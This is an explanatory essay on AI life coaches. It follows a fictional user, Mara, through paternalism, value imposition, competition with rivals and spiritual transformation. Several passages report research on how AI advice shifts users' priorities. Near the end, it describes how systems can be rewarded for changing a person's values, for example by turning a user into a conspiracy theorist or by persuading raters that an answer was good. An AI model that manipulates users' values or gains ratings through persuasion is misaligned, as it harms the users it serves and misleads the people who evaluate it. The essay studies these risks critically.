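AI systems also often reach their results in ways nobody can follow. An app can help people make more informed choices only if it gives them reasons they can understand. Kühler fears that an app will infantilise people if it just tells them what to eat and they obey. Their trust may also be misplaced, because a definition of health that suits most users may not suit a particular group.

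Since Kühler wrote in 2021, language models have made it easier for Mara to disagree with a recommendation, because they can explain it in ordinary words and answer her questions about it. But a fluent explanation may not describe what actually produced the advice, so she should still check the facts in it.

### Sunstein's case for choice engines

The best-known case for letting AI steer people comes from Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard and co-author of the book *Nudge*. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024), which appeared in a law journal in 2025, proposes "choice engines", tools that use information about a person and her preferences to recommend, for example, a car, a fridge or a pension plan. A moderately paternalistic engine might show an "are you sure?" message or require extra clicks before she can choose a plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one might block the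 plan.

The argument has three premises:

1. People harm their future selves through ignorance and bias.
2. AI can correct this for each person individually.
3. People remain free to choose something else.

If all three are true, choice engines can improve people's lives without taking away their freedom. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) presents this as a liberal programme that also respects people's dignity, and connects it with Mill's and the economist Friedrich Hayek's defences of free choice.

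Sunstein calls the costs that people impose on their future selves "internalities". A major cause is present bias, which means caring less about one's own future than uncertainty and interest would reasonably justify. One study found that American car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted to present value, like only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Such buyers would turn down a car that cost $4,000 more but saved $8,000 in fuel, because they would value those savings at only $1,280 to $3,120.

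Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Other studies found that buyers respond strongly to petrol prices, and that more information about fuel economy doesn't change which car they choose. A more basic objection is that a preference for the present isn't always a mistake. If we think of a person as a series of selves, today's Mara might reasonably care less about the Mara of 2080. Sunstein assumes that she remains one person and should take her whole life into account. Even then, people can be too patient, and Sunstein warns that they may miss a great deal by waiting. A longevity coach that always put Mara's future ahead of her present would also be biased.

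The second premise addresses a weakness of policies that treat everyone alike, which is that they can fail the people who most need help. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who lack it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and people in a large sample would on average have paid about a dollar not to see them. An average effect can hide this problem. For example, if a bedtime reminder sends 50 good sleepers to bed 20 minutes earlier than they need and has no effect on 50 bad sleepers, the average user goes to bed 10 minutes earlier, which looks like a success, but nobody is better off. A system that could identify who needed the reminder could send it only to them.

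Sunstein warns that the system may know too little about people's tastes, that it may have learned biases from human writing, and that its makers may use what it knows to exploit people. But to correct a bias, even an accurate system with honest makers needs a standard for what Mara would choose without that bias. *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI* by the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, objects that the engine itself ends up supplying this standard. Mara's behaviour can't supply it, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies. She can supply part of it by saying which of her habits she regards as mistakes. A choice engine that worked only from her list would largely escape the objection, but it would correct much less than Sunstein hopes.

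The Cosmos Institute's main objection concerns freedom of choice. Sunstein mostly worries about engines that fail or cheat, whereas the Cosmos Institute thinks engines that work well are the greatest danger. Its argument draws on Mill, who valued choosing partly because people know their own circumstances. AI may come to know these better than they do. But Mill also thought that people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles, and the Cosmos Institute thinks Sunstein neglects this point. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years keeps every option and gets better results, but she may lose the ability to evaluate the options herself. As her judgement weakens, she has more reason to defer to the engine and becomes less able to notice if it stops serving her.

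As evidence, the Cosmos Institute cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on exams they took without it. This supports the idea that help can interfere with learning, but the study concerns schoolwork, not adults' judgement about their own lives. People also hand over many decisions without becoming less free. If an engine picks Mara's fridge, she loses some skill at comparing fridges but saves an evening of doing it herself.

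The objection is stronger for decisions through which people work out what they care about. Mara may learn how much she values her friends by repeatedly having to choose between seeing them and sleeping, and sometimes regretting her choice. A coach that always recommended the right choice would deprive her of this. It could reduce the loss by asking what she thinks before recommending anything, and by giving no advice on some choices.

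The protection that the third premise gives is also limited. Sunstein describes freedom of choice as a presumption that strong enough evidence of harm can override, and argues that bans and requirements are sometimes justified. So the argument for choice engines doesn't guarantee that people can always opt out. That guarantee would have to come from somewhere else, such as the law or the product's design.

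### What people accept

Research suggests that many users distinguish between a coach that suggests and one that acts. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study in which 305 participants considered AI assistants with different levels of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism, in the loose sense of mild steering, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), a companion study of 272 people, found that participants most often preferred to delegate part of a task.

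Participants in the field study resisted fully autonomous actions but didn't always regard them as reducing their autonomy. Perhaps they expected mistakes, or just disliked surprises. Their reasons are worth studying because better software would remove an objection based on mistakes but not one based on who should decide. People who live with an assistant for a year may come to accept things they reject in a scenario.

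People's acceptance of mild steering doesn't show that it is harmless. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises the concern that people normally push back against restrictions, but can't do so if they don't notice them. Developers may have a commercial reason to keep restrictions unnoticed. In a pilot study reported in *Losing Control!*, Finze, Trapp and Haug (2024) found that awareness of manipulation by AI weakened people's sense of control, which made them less willing to engage with the AI.

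### Asking the coach to overrule you

People who would resent a coach for cancelling their dinner might still ask it in advance to do so. On Sunday, Mara tells her coach, "Cancel anything after nine on the night before a big meeting, even if I object." On Wednesday she books a late table for Thursday, the night before a big meeting, and on Thursday afternoon she objects to the coach cancelling it. Philosophers call an advance instruction like Mara's a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

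It is unclear whether the coach would be acting paternalistically if it obeyed Sunday's instruction. Mara consented in advance, so on one reading obeying doesn't meet Dworkin's definition, but it would override what she wants now. Ignoring the instruction could also be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account. If the coach did so because it thought Mara ought to keep her options open, it would be replacing her judgement about how to manage herself with its own.

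Mara's Sunday and Thursday instructions both have a claim to authority. On Sunday she was rested, could see the whole week ahead and knew from experience how she behaves on Thursdays. But we normally let people change their minds and treat a new instruction as cancelling an old one. On Thursday she also knows things she didn't know on Sunday, and she is the one who will miss the dinner. The planning self is not always wiser, since Sunday's rule may have come from anxiety about the partnership.

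If Mara on Sunday and Mara on Thursday were separate people, the first would have no more right to bind the second than to bind a colleague. If they are one person, as Sunstein assumes, both instructions are hers, and their dates don't settle which one to follow. The rule's purpose helps to decide. Mara made it to defeat a wish she could foresee, such as wanting to stay out because the evening is fun. It has authority over that wish, but much less over a reason she hadn't foreseen, such as a friend's bad news.

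The coach therefore needs a way to tell when Mara has validly released it from her earlier instruction. It could apply Feinberg's requirements and check that she is informed, calm and free of pressure, and that she has thought about it. But then the coach has to judge her state of mind, and it could treat her irritation at being overruled as proof that she isn't calm.

A better approach is for Mara to decide on Sunday how she can get out of the rule. For example, she might have to wait 20 minutes and then confirm, without having to convince the coach. A passing temptation will often fade in that time, but she will still want to help a friend in crisis. Emergencies should release her immediately. The length of the wait should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If Mara goes to dinner and regrets it, she loses some sleep, so that rule should be easy to get out of. Someone who has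 asked for protection from late-night gambling might sensibly choose to wait until the next day before moving any savings.

The original instruction has to meet the same standard as the release. Mara needs to know what the coach will do in her name, including what it will tell her friends, and to agree without pressure from her firm. The instruction also needs an end date. Mill opposed enforcing contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, because anyone who signs one gives up all their future freedom. A rule about a few evenings is very different, but it would be slightly more like one of those contracts if Mara could never revoke it. If she makes the rule to get through a busy spring, it should lapse in June unless she renews it.

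## Success and the imposition of other people's values

Value imposition means judging or steering a person's life by a standard that is not their own. Unlike paternalism, it doesn't require interfering with the person's choices, so a coach that never overrules Mara can still impose values on her if it judges her life by somebody else's standard. A coach can also be paternalistic without imposing values.

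| | The standard is Mara's own | The standard is someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| **The coach interferes without asking** | Paternalism only: it turns down a client dinner for her because she has said that her sister's birthday comes first | Both: it withdraws her application for partnership because its developers think balance matters more than rank |
| **The coach doesn't interfere** | Neither: it tells her that she has met two of the six clients on her own list | Value imposition only: it congratulates her on a 70-hour week and calls an evening spent teaching unproductive |

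When a coach imposes values on Mara without interfering with her choices, the imposition is easy to miss because she keeps all her options and knows about them. It also needn't be for her good. If her firm pays for the coach, the coach's praise for a 70-hour week may serve the firm.

Someone can introduce an outside standard without imposing it. A friend who asks Mara whether she enjoys her work is suggesting a test she may not have considered. If she thinks about it and accepts it, the test becomes hers. A coach imposes a standard when it scores her by that standard without telling her, or treats it as the only one.

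### A word without a standard

Success is a good test for value imposition because someone has to supply a standard before it can be judged. Of three 50-year-old lawyers who trained together, one might be a partner with a large income who rarely sees her children, another might run a training department for a third of the pay, and the last might have left to open a small practice with two friends. Which of them is most successful depends on whether the standard is income, influence on younger lawyers or control over one's own time.

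Mara has said that she wants to be a partner, but suppose she had typed only "I want to succeed at work". The coach could ask what she means. If it went straight to advice, its standard of success would come from somewhere other than Mara.

One source of an AI coach's values is the text its model learned from. Jeripity Venkata (2026) points out in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* that English-language self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts are heavily individualist. HR guides and management forums, however, usually tell employees to work within the hierarchy. A model trained on both might advise Mara to put her ambitions before her family's wishes but to avoid contradicting the managing partner. Developers may not know they have taught a model a preference. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026)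 found that ordinary-looking training data can unexpectedly make a model favour academic careers.

Other people's values also enter a model through developers' guidelines, which include written rules and the criteria for rating the model's answers during training. Raters from individualist societies may find an answer more helpful if it encourages independence, and training then makes such answers more common.

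Product metrics can also influence what counts as success. If the developer counts how many goals users complete each month, success will tend to mean something Mara can finish in a month. "Bill 180 hours in March" is such a goal, but "become someone junior colleagues trust" isn't, so a coach built to raise the count would steer her towards billing.

### What the models favour

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) gives the example of a college student who asks an AI assistant for career advice. Any answer puts some weight on money, fulfilment and the family's expectations, even if the student hasn't mentioned them. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used Claude models to analyse 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 in which the reply called for interpretation more than facts. They counted any consideration that seemed to guide a reply as a value. For example,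 if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role expresses personal agency, while advice to use it to build new skills expresses professional growth.

Claude's replies expressed at least one value in nearly 99% of the conversations, but users stated one in only 45%. This gap is partly due to the method, which counted values that Claude implied but counted users' values only if they put them into words. Still, a model often has to answer without being told what the user cares about. When Claude had values to respond to, it usually supported them. It did so in about 43% of all conversations, reframed the user's values in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. Users who state their own standard therefore seem fairly well protected against having another imposed on them, at least with the Claude models of that time.

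When a user hasn't stated a standard, models tend to favour personal growth. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, for men, women, careers and friendships. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each one. The researchers sorted these values into four groups:

- exploration and growth
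- achievement and impact
- security and stability
- benevolence and connection

They then made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an option in every dilemma, and counted how often the models favoured each group of values when it conflicted with another.

All three models chose benevolence and connection least often. In career dilemmas, each model clearly preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so their order doesn't explain the result. If Mara asked one of these models whether to take a promotion in another city or stay near her sister, it would probably lean towards the promotion.

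Chen and colleagues show a pattern in the models' choices, but their evidence that the pattern is a bias is weaker. They compared the choices with an even split, not with what thoughtful people would have chosen. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship may have good reason to end it. The models also had to choose without asking questions or explaining their choices, whereas a coach can do both.

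*CCD-Bench* (2025) gave models several culturally legitimate options for the same decision. The models tended to choose options associated with Nordic and Germanic countries, and regularly justified them by appealing to performance and the future. The paper describes the resulting advice as "achievement-first". Its prompts were all in English, which may have contributed to these choices.

### Advice for ten countries

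Jeripity Venkata tested whether models adapt their advice to where a user comes from. In the audit, Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas from users in ten countries, sometimes in English and sometimes in the local language. In one dilemma, an eldest child has a great job offer abroad but ageing parents at home. In another, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career after the wedding.

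Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family, community or authority first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with each country's answers to related questions in the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The published scores give these averages for four of the countries:

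| Country | Advice | Survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The models did adapt to some extent, giving Indian users much less individualist advice than American users. Nigerian users got advice close to what Americans got, although Nigeria's survey answers were the most collectivist of the ten countries. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models having learned an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

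Jeripity Venkata describes the advice as Western-style, but it was more individualist than even the Americans' survey answers. This may be because the two scales don't measure quite the same thing. Survey respondents say what they think of divorce in general, for example, whereas the advice is for one person who has been unhappily married for years. The comparison between countries is more reliable than the size of any one gap, but it still rests on ten dilemmas, machine translation and AI judges that may share the models' bias.

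Bias also varied by subject and was strongest on marriage and women's careers. But when an employee was sure that a manager had made a harmful decision, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey predicted. Such advice could encourage Mara to put work before family and discourage her from challenging how her firm awards partnerships.

Matching advice to national averages wouldn't solve the problem. A Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot whether to give up her career may be asking because she disagrees with her relatives. A coach that gave her the average Nigerian view would impose her neighbours' values in place of Silicon Valley's. Her country is a reason to ask her about family obligations, but the coach can't infer from it how much they matter to her.

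### An experiment with advice that took no side

A coach could try to avoid imposing values by setting out the considerations and leaving the decision to the user. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this on 200 adults in the United States. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their plan beforehand.

In each of the experiment's three rounds, participants read a real dilemma posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person who posted it, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was about a man considering a better-paid, more senior job in another city, which would mean leaving a place he and his partner both liked. The other two were about a teenager choosing between personal training and law, and a young man about to move out although his family relied on his rent and care.

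The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 participants spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each). The researchers had instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-generated text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

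The questionnaire described people with various values, and participants rated how similar each person was to them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers into openness to change ($O$), self-enhancement ($E$), which covers achievement and power, conservation ($C$), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence ($T$), which covers care for others. They subtracted each participant's average rating, so that only the relative importance of the values counted, and calculated

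$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}.$$

The weights are the numbers of questions in each group. A positive score means that the participant put personal interests ahead of social ones.

All four groups started with negative scores, but the scores of the three chatbot groups became positive after the conversations. Compared with the change in the group that read the fixed text, personal focus rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37) with Gemini. These are medium-sized effects. Most of the change came from self-enhancement. Participants became more interested in achievement and power, while their ratings of care for others hardly fell.

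The effect was brief. In the third round, participants advised on a new dilemma without AI, and the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, which could easily be due to chance. The three chatbot groups had moved in the same direction on average, but their members' advice hadn't become more alike, although each person reused some words and ideas from their own conversation. How much participants liked the chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved, so Mara couldn't judge whether a coach was influencing her by how much she liked it.

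Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model that withholds its verdict can still influence people through the considerations it emphasises. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and ten minutes of talking to a friend or thinking alone might have had a similar effect. The researchers also didn't score which option participants recommended, so it's unknown whether the shift changed anyone's advice. Finally, the dilemmas belonged to strangers. People making their own decisions may hold more firmly to their priorities, or they may talk for longer and be influenced more.

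A brief shift in someone's priorities can still matter if they make a lasting decision during it. If Mara accepts a job in another city at the end of a conversation with her coach, she will still have the job after her priorities shift back. She would lose very little by waiting until the next day, and a coach could suggest this before any big decision.

### Can a coach be neutral?

Suppose Mara tells her coach, "I want to bill more hours than anyone else in the office this year, even if I see nobody." On one view, the coach should simply help. Her goal is lawful, she is entitled to decide how to use her year, and sensible people disagree about whether this would waste it. An AI coach that promoted one idea of the good life would also reach millions of people, so its mistakes would do so too, whereas a human coach might have only 20 clients. Sunstein's liberal programme is close to this view,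 since it would use AI to fill gaps in people's knowledge while leaving them free to choose their own way of life.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, disagree. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems that support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness and so couldn't describe a good life. A system can follow every safety rule and still flatter people, distract them or leave them dependent. Laukkonen and colleagues also point out that people go to doctors and lawyers for judgement, not just to give them instructions, and still make the final choice themselves.

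They don't want developers to impose one idea of flourishing. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals for her. They would also let people choose a system that just follows instructions. So if Mara has asked her coach to keep an eye on her friendships, it should question her plan to see nobody, but if she has asked it only to carry out her plans, it should help her bill the hours. The two sides therefore disagree only about what a coach should do for users who haven't made their wishes clear.

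Neutrality is hardest to defend when the coach has to decide what to mention. If it warns Mara that long hours are bad for her heart but doesn't mention loneliness, it has treated one harm as more important than the other. It can't avoid this by listing every possible harm, because she would stop reading. Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can move people in one direction even when its answers are meant to be neutral.

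But the effort isn't pointless, because developers could run the same kind of experiment on their own coach and change its prompts until users' priorities stopped shifting. They would be assuming that users' original priorities were the right ones to preserve, which isn't always true. Someone who has never thought about her friendships might reasonably value them more after a good conversation. But the developers would still be assuming much less than if they relied on a full theory of how Mara should live.

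*Positive Alignment* leaves open who may define flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues list individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. They admit that there is no "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any given choice of values unhelpful or even harmful. Their own proposal also favours particular values, liberty and pluralism, which they acknowledge some cultures reject.

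The proposal's aim of promoting flourishing can also conflict with making it "user-authored", because users can write goals that are bad for them on almost any account of flourishing. If the coach always defers to the user, it differs from a neutral coach only in asking better questions. If it sometimes resists, it needs a standard that the user didn't write, and it can then be accused of imposing that standard. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, but they don't settle the question.

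They propose spreading the power to choose values across many institutions. Communities could adapt a general model to their own norms, and users could choose among competing packages, such as a homeschooling package from an educational charity. This would be better than one company setting the values for everybody. But a community can impose values on its members just as a company can on its users. If Mara's firm supplied a coach adapted to its own norms, the coach would probably measure her success in billable hours. Choosing a package herself would be better, but she would need to know already what she values, and people often want a coach to help them find that out.

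A coach can't be completely neutral, but it can impose other people's values much less than it might. When Mara says that she wants to succeed, it can ask what success would look like before it gives any advice. If she doesn't know, it can show her how the same year would look judged by income, by friendship and by what she learned. If it has to make an assumption, it can tell her so that she can correct it. Laukkonen and colleagues would probably accept all of this, and most defenders of neutrality could too.

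### Rivals and bystanders

A coach that perfectly serves Mara's own standard of success may still leave other people worse off, because success is partly comparative. If her firm has one partnership to award and two equally good candidates, one of them will miss out however well both are coached.

Suppose the partnership is worth 100 points to each candidate, and a coach can get its user to work extra hours that cost her 20 points in sleep and time with friends. If both candidates do the same, each has a 50% chance. If only one works the extra hours, that candidate's chance rises to 90%. The expected results are:

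| | Rival works normal hours | Rival works extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara works normal hours** | 50 each | Mara 10, rival 70 |
| **Mara works extra hours** | Mara 70, rival 10 | 30 each |

Mara does better by working the extra hours whatever her rival does, and the same is true for the rival. If each has a coach that gives her the best advice, both will therefore work the extra hours and end up with 30 points instead of 50. Each could truthfully say that her coach had helped, because she would have had only 10 points if her rival had worked the extra hours and she had not.

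Not all success is like this. If Mara learns to write clearer contracts, her clients benefit and no colleague has to get worse at writing them. Competition can also benefit outsiders, for instance if both candidates find better ways to serve clients. The loss is greatest when the extra effort only changes who wins, as when candidates stay late to be seen at the office.

It isn't obvious what a coach should do about such a race. If it secretly held Mara back for the good of the group, it would betray her, and a rival with a different coach would win. If the same product coaches both candidates, it also has a conflict of interest, and Mara would want to know whether anything she tells it could affect the advice her rival gets. The coach can tell her that she is in a race and help her propose a limit on everyone's hours, but only the firm can impose it. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly warn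 that markets of AI agents competing on people's behalf may amplify zero-sum competition, in which one side gains only what another loses, and they want institutions that reward cooperation.

Losing a fair competition is different from being wronged. Mara's rival has no complaint if Mara wins by doing better work, but would have one if the coach helped Mara take credit for the rival's work. Between these cases are many lawful but shabby tactics, such as scheduling an important client meeting for the week when the rival is on leave. A coach that served any lawful goal would help Mara use them. If it refused, it wouldn't be imposing a view of the good life on her, because it would be objecting to how she treats somebody else.

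A coach will find it harder to notice harm to bystanders, because they aren't in the conversation. If Mara drops her evening teaching to meet more clients, her junior colleagues lose their teacher, and if she moves to another city, her sister loses time with her. The coach hears about these people only from Mara, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested already tend to put connection last. The coach could at least ask Mara who else the plan affects and whether she has spoken to them. She may still decide to stop teaching, but she could find someone to take over the class first.

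## Enlightenment and changes to the person being served

Mara's third goal is to "wake up" spiritually, which would change the person who has to judge whether the coaching worked.

### What the word means

The English word "enlightenment" covers several different ideas. Buddhists usually speak of *bodhi*, or awakening. In the Theravada Buddhism of Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia, a fully awakened person has understood that nothing lasts and that there is no fixed self, and has stopped craving. Mahayana Buddhists, who are most numerous in East Asia and Tibet, aim to become buddhas so that they can free all other beings. In Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, liberation means recognising that one's true self was never separate from ultimate reality. Advaita therefore affirms an eternal self that most Buddhists deny. Many people today mean something looser, such as being calmer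 and less preoccupied with themselves. If a coach starts work on "waking up" without asking Mara which of these she means, it decides for her whether to follow a religion, and which one.

Whichever meaning Mara picks, the goal is hard to optimise. In many Buddhist accounts, craving causes suffering, even when the craving is for spiritual attainment. If the coach gives her a daily awakening score, she has one more thing to crave. Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Japanese Zen master, taught that sitting in meditation is already an expression of awakening, so it does not produce awakening as a later result.

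It can make sense to want awakening, even if awakening means the end of desire. In an early Buddhist text, a brahmin named Unnabha objects that nobody can use desire to get rid of desire. The monk Ānanda asks whether Unnabha had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether that desire ended when he arrived. Unnabha agrees that it did, and Ānanda says the desire for awakening ends in the same way. But this reply doesn't justify a coach that relies on scores and streaks, because app designers use those to keep people wanting the next one.

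Reports of enlightenment are also hard to check. Under the early Buddhist monastic code, a monk who knowingly makes a false claim to a high spiritual state loses his place in the order. The rule exempts monks who honestly overestimate themselves, so its compilers evidently thought a sincere report could be wrong. A coach that learned from its users' reports would learn to produce people who say they are awakened. Minutes of meditation and ratings of calm are easier to record, but Mara could meditate for an hour a day, feel very calm and still be as self-absorbed as ever.

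### Choosing without knowing what it is like

The philosopher L. A. Paul has written the best-known account of choices that change the chooser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches someone what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences or goals. Tasting a durian for the first time meets only the first condition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that hearing the fruit smells like dead rats doesn't tell you what it tastes like or how much you will value it. Becoming a parent usually meets both conditions, and some philosophers say the same of religious conversion. An awakening that ended Mara's craving would presumably meet both too.

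Such experiences are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which a person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Mara can't put a value on being awakened if she doesn't know what it is like, and awakening may change her values. She may not regard the awakened person as herself in the sense that matters for self-interest. The philosopher Rebecca Chan makes this point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that the chance of infinite happiness makes it sensible to try to believe in God. If faith would turn a non-believer into somebody else, the non-believer may not benefit from the believer's happiness.

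Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. You can learn something about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling, and Mara can learn something about awakening from a weekend retreat. People can also choose sensibly without knowing what an experience is like. If everyone who looks into a mystery box comes away pleased but unable to describe what they saw, you have a good reason to look. Paul replies that a person who relies on other people's ratings is no longer choosing by her own sense of what her life will be like. Sarah Moss adds that even if half of those who try something find it wonderful, Mara can't conclude that she has an even chance of finding it wonderful unless she knows she isn't in a group for whom it usually goes badly. This matters for meditation because the people who write books about their awakening are mostly those for whom it went well.

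Agnes Callard's account, based on aspiration, is more hopeful. Someone who wants to appreciate wine starts with only a vague idea of what she is trying to taste, but she can reasonably take lessons because she expects to understand their point better as she learns. Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly suggests approaching large changes through smaller, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Mara could meditate for ten minutes a day, then go on a retreat, and only later think about leaving her job.

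Small steps are safer, but they can add up to a change the person never agreed to. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences happen gradually. Mara might agree to each of 500 short sessions but never to their combined effect, so a coach can't assume that she has accepted a new set of values because she kept attending.

### Which Mara should the coach satisfy?

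Suppose the coach could see how both paths would turn out. If it leaves Mara's ambition alone, she will go on rating her life 8 out of 10. If it trains her in detachment, she will leave the firm, stop planning for old age and live very simply. The present Mara rates that life 2, because she used "waking up" to mean becoming a calmer partner, but the detached Mara rates it 10.

| | Present Mara's rating | Later Mara's rating |
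|---|---|---|
| **The coach leaves her ambition alone** | 8 | 8 |
| **The coach trains her in detachment** | 2 | 10 |

Ambition scores 8 and detachment 2 by Mara's initial values, but detachment scores 10 and ambition 8 by the values she ends up with. Each result is correct by its own standard, and knowing more about Mara's ratings would not settle which standard to use.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever happens. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers everything that affects her judgement, including her values, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change $\theta$. If $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, and the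 process runs from step 0 to a final state $H$, then three of the possible objectives are

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(x_t), \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t).$$

The first scores every step by the values the person started with, the second by the values she ended up with, and the third by the values she holds at that step.

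Under the real-time objective, whether the coach changes Mara's values depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the change takes five years, and she rates each of those years 2 and each later year 10. Over ten years, detachment scores $5 \times 2 + 5 \times 10 = 60$, and ambition scores 80. Over forty years, detachment scores $5 \times 2 + 35 \times 10 = 360$, and ambition scores 320. The coach would therefore leave her values alone if it planned ten years ahead, but change them if it planned forty years ahead.

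Carroll and colleagues give a less appealing example with the same structure. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but it converts him and he rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of his real-time ratings does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, this objective always rewards changing a person's values if the system plans far enough ahead and the new values are easier to satisfy.

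Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead has more incentive to use it than one that plans further ahead.

Sticking to initial values has its own problems. If a therapy chatbot learned a user's values while he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking, it would keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Sticking to initial values also doesn't guarantee that the user stays the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant turns him into one, and he then hates the life. The assistant should still keep encouraging him, according to his initial values. Mara could be in his position if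 she romanticised monastic life, entered a monastery on her coach's advice and was miserable there.

### Eight rules and no winner

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose values count. Here is what each implies for Mara, assuming she would have stayed ambitious without the coach.

| Rule | Recommendation for Mara | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Values held at each moment | Ambition over 10 years, detachment over 40 | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
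| Final values | Detachment | Permits any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial values | Ambition | Can lock in her old values or make her later self miserable |
| Values she would have had without the coach | Ambition | Gives up on helping her values improve |
| Values held at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Ambition | May leave the coach little to do |
| The next step only | Ambition | Misses long-term harm and makes the coach less useful |
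| One set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make it |
| Only changes that no version of her would rate below having no coach | Ambition | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for how an AI should act when it can change what a person wants, and concludes that each either risks influence the person wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. The last rule, which the paper proposes, never harms any version of the person by that version's own standards, but it lets a single version veto a change that all the others would welcome. For example, a person who loves drinking could veto a recovery that her later, sober self would welcome.

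The examples are deliberately simple and show only that each rule can fail, not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly how a person's values will change, whereas a real coach would have to guess, which makes the problem harder. But people often help friends through big changes without a theory of whose values count, and Carroll and colleagues hope AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

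Some existing systems follow rules similar to these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks are close to the real-time rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to the final-values rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a high rating by persuading its reader that it was good.

### Sharing the decision between selves

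Richard Pettigrew thinks it is a mistake to pick one self and ignore the rest. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values, and the self who happens to be deciding has to act on behalf of them all. She does this by giving each self a weight and averaging their ratings. If the present Mara gets weight $w$ and the later Mara gets the rest, detachment scores

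$$2w + 10(1 - w) = 10 - 8w.$$

This exceeds ambition's score of 8 only if $w$ is below one quarter. With equal weights, detachment scores 6, so the coach should leave her ambition alone. Mara may choose the weights herself, but Pettigrew thinks she must give her other selves some weight unless their values are morally abhorrent, though she may give less to a self she hardly recognises.

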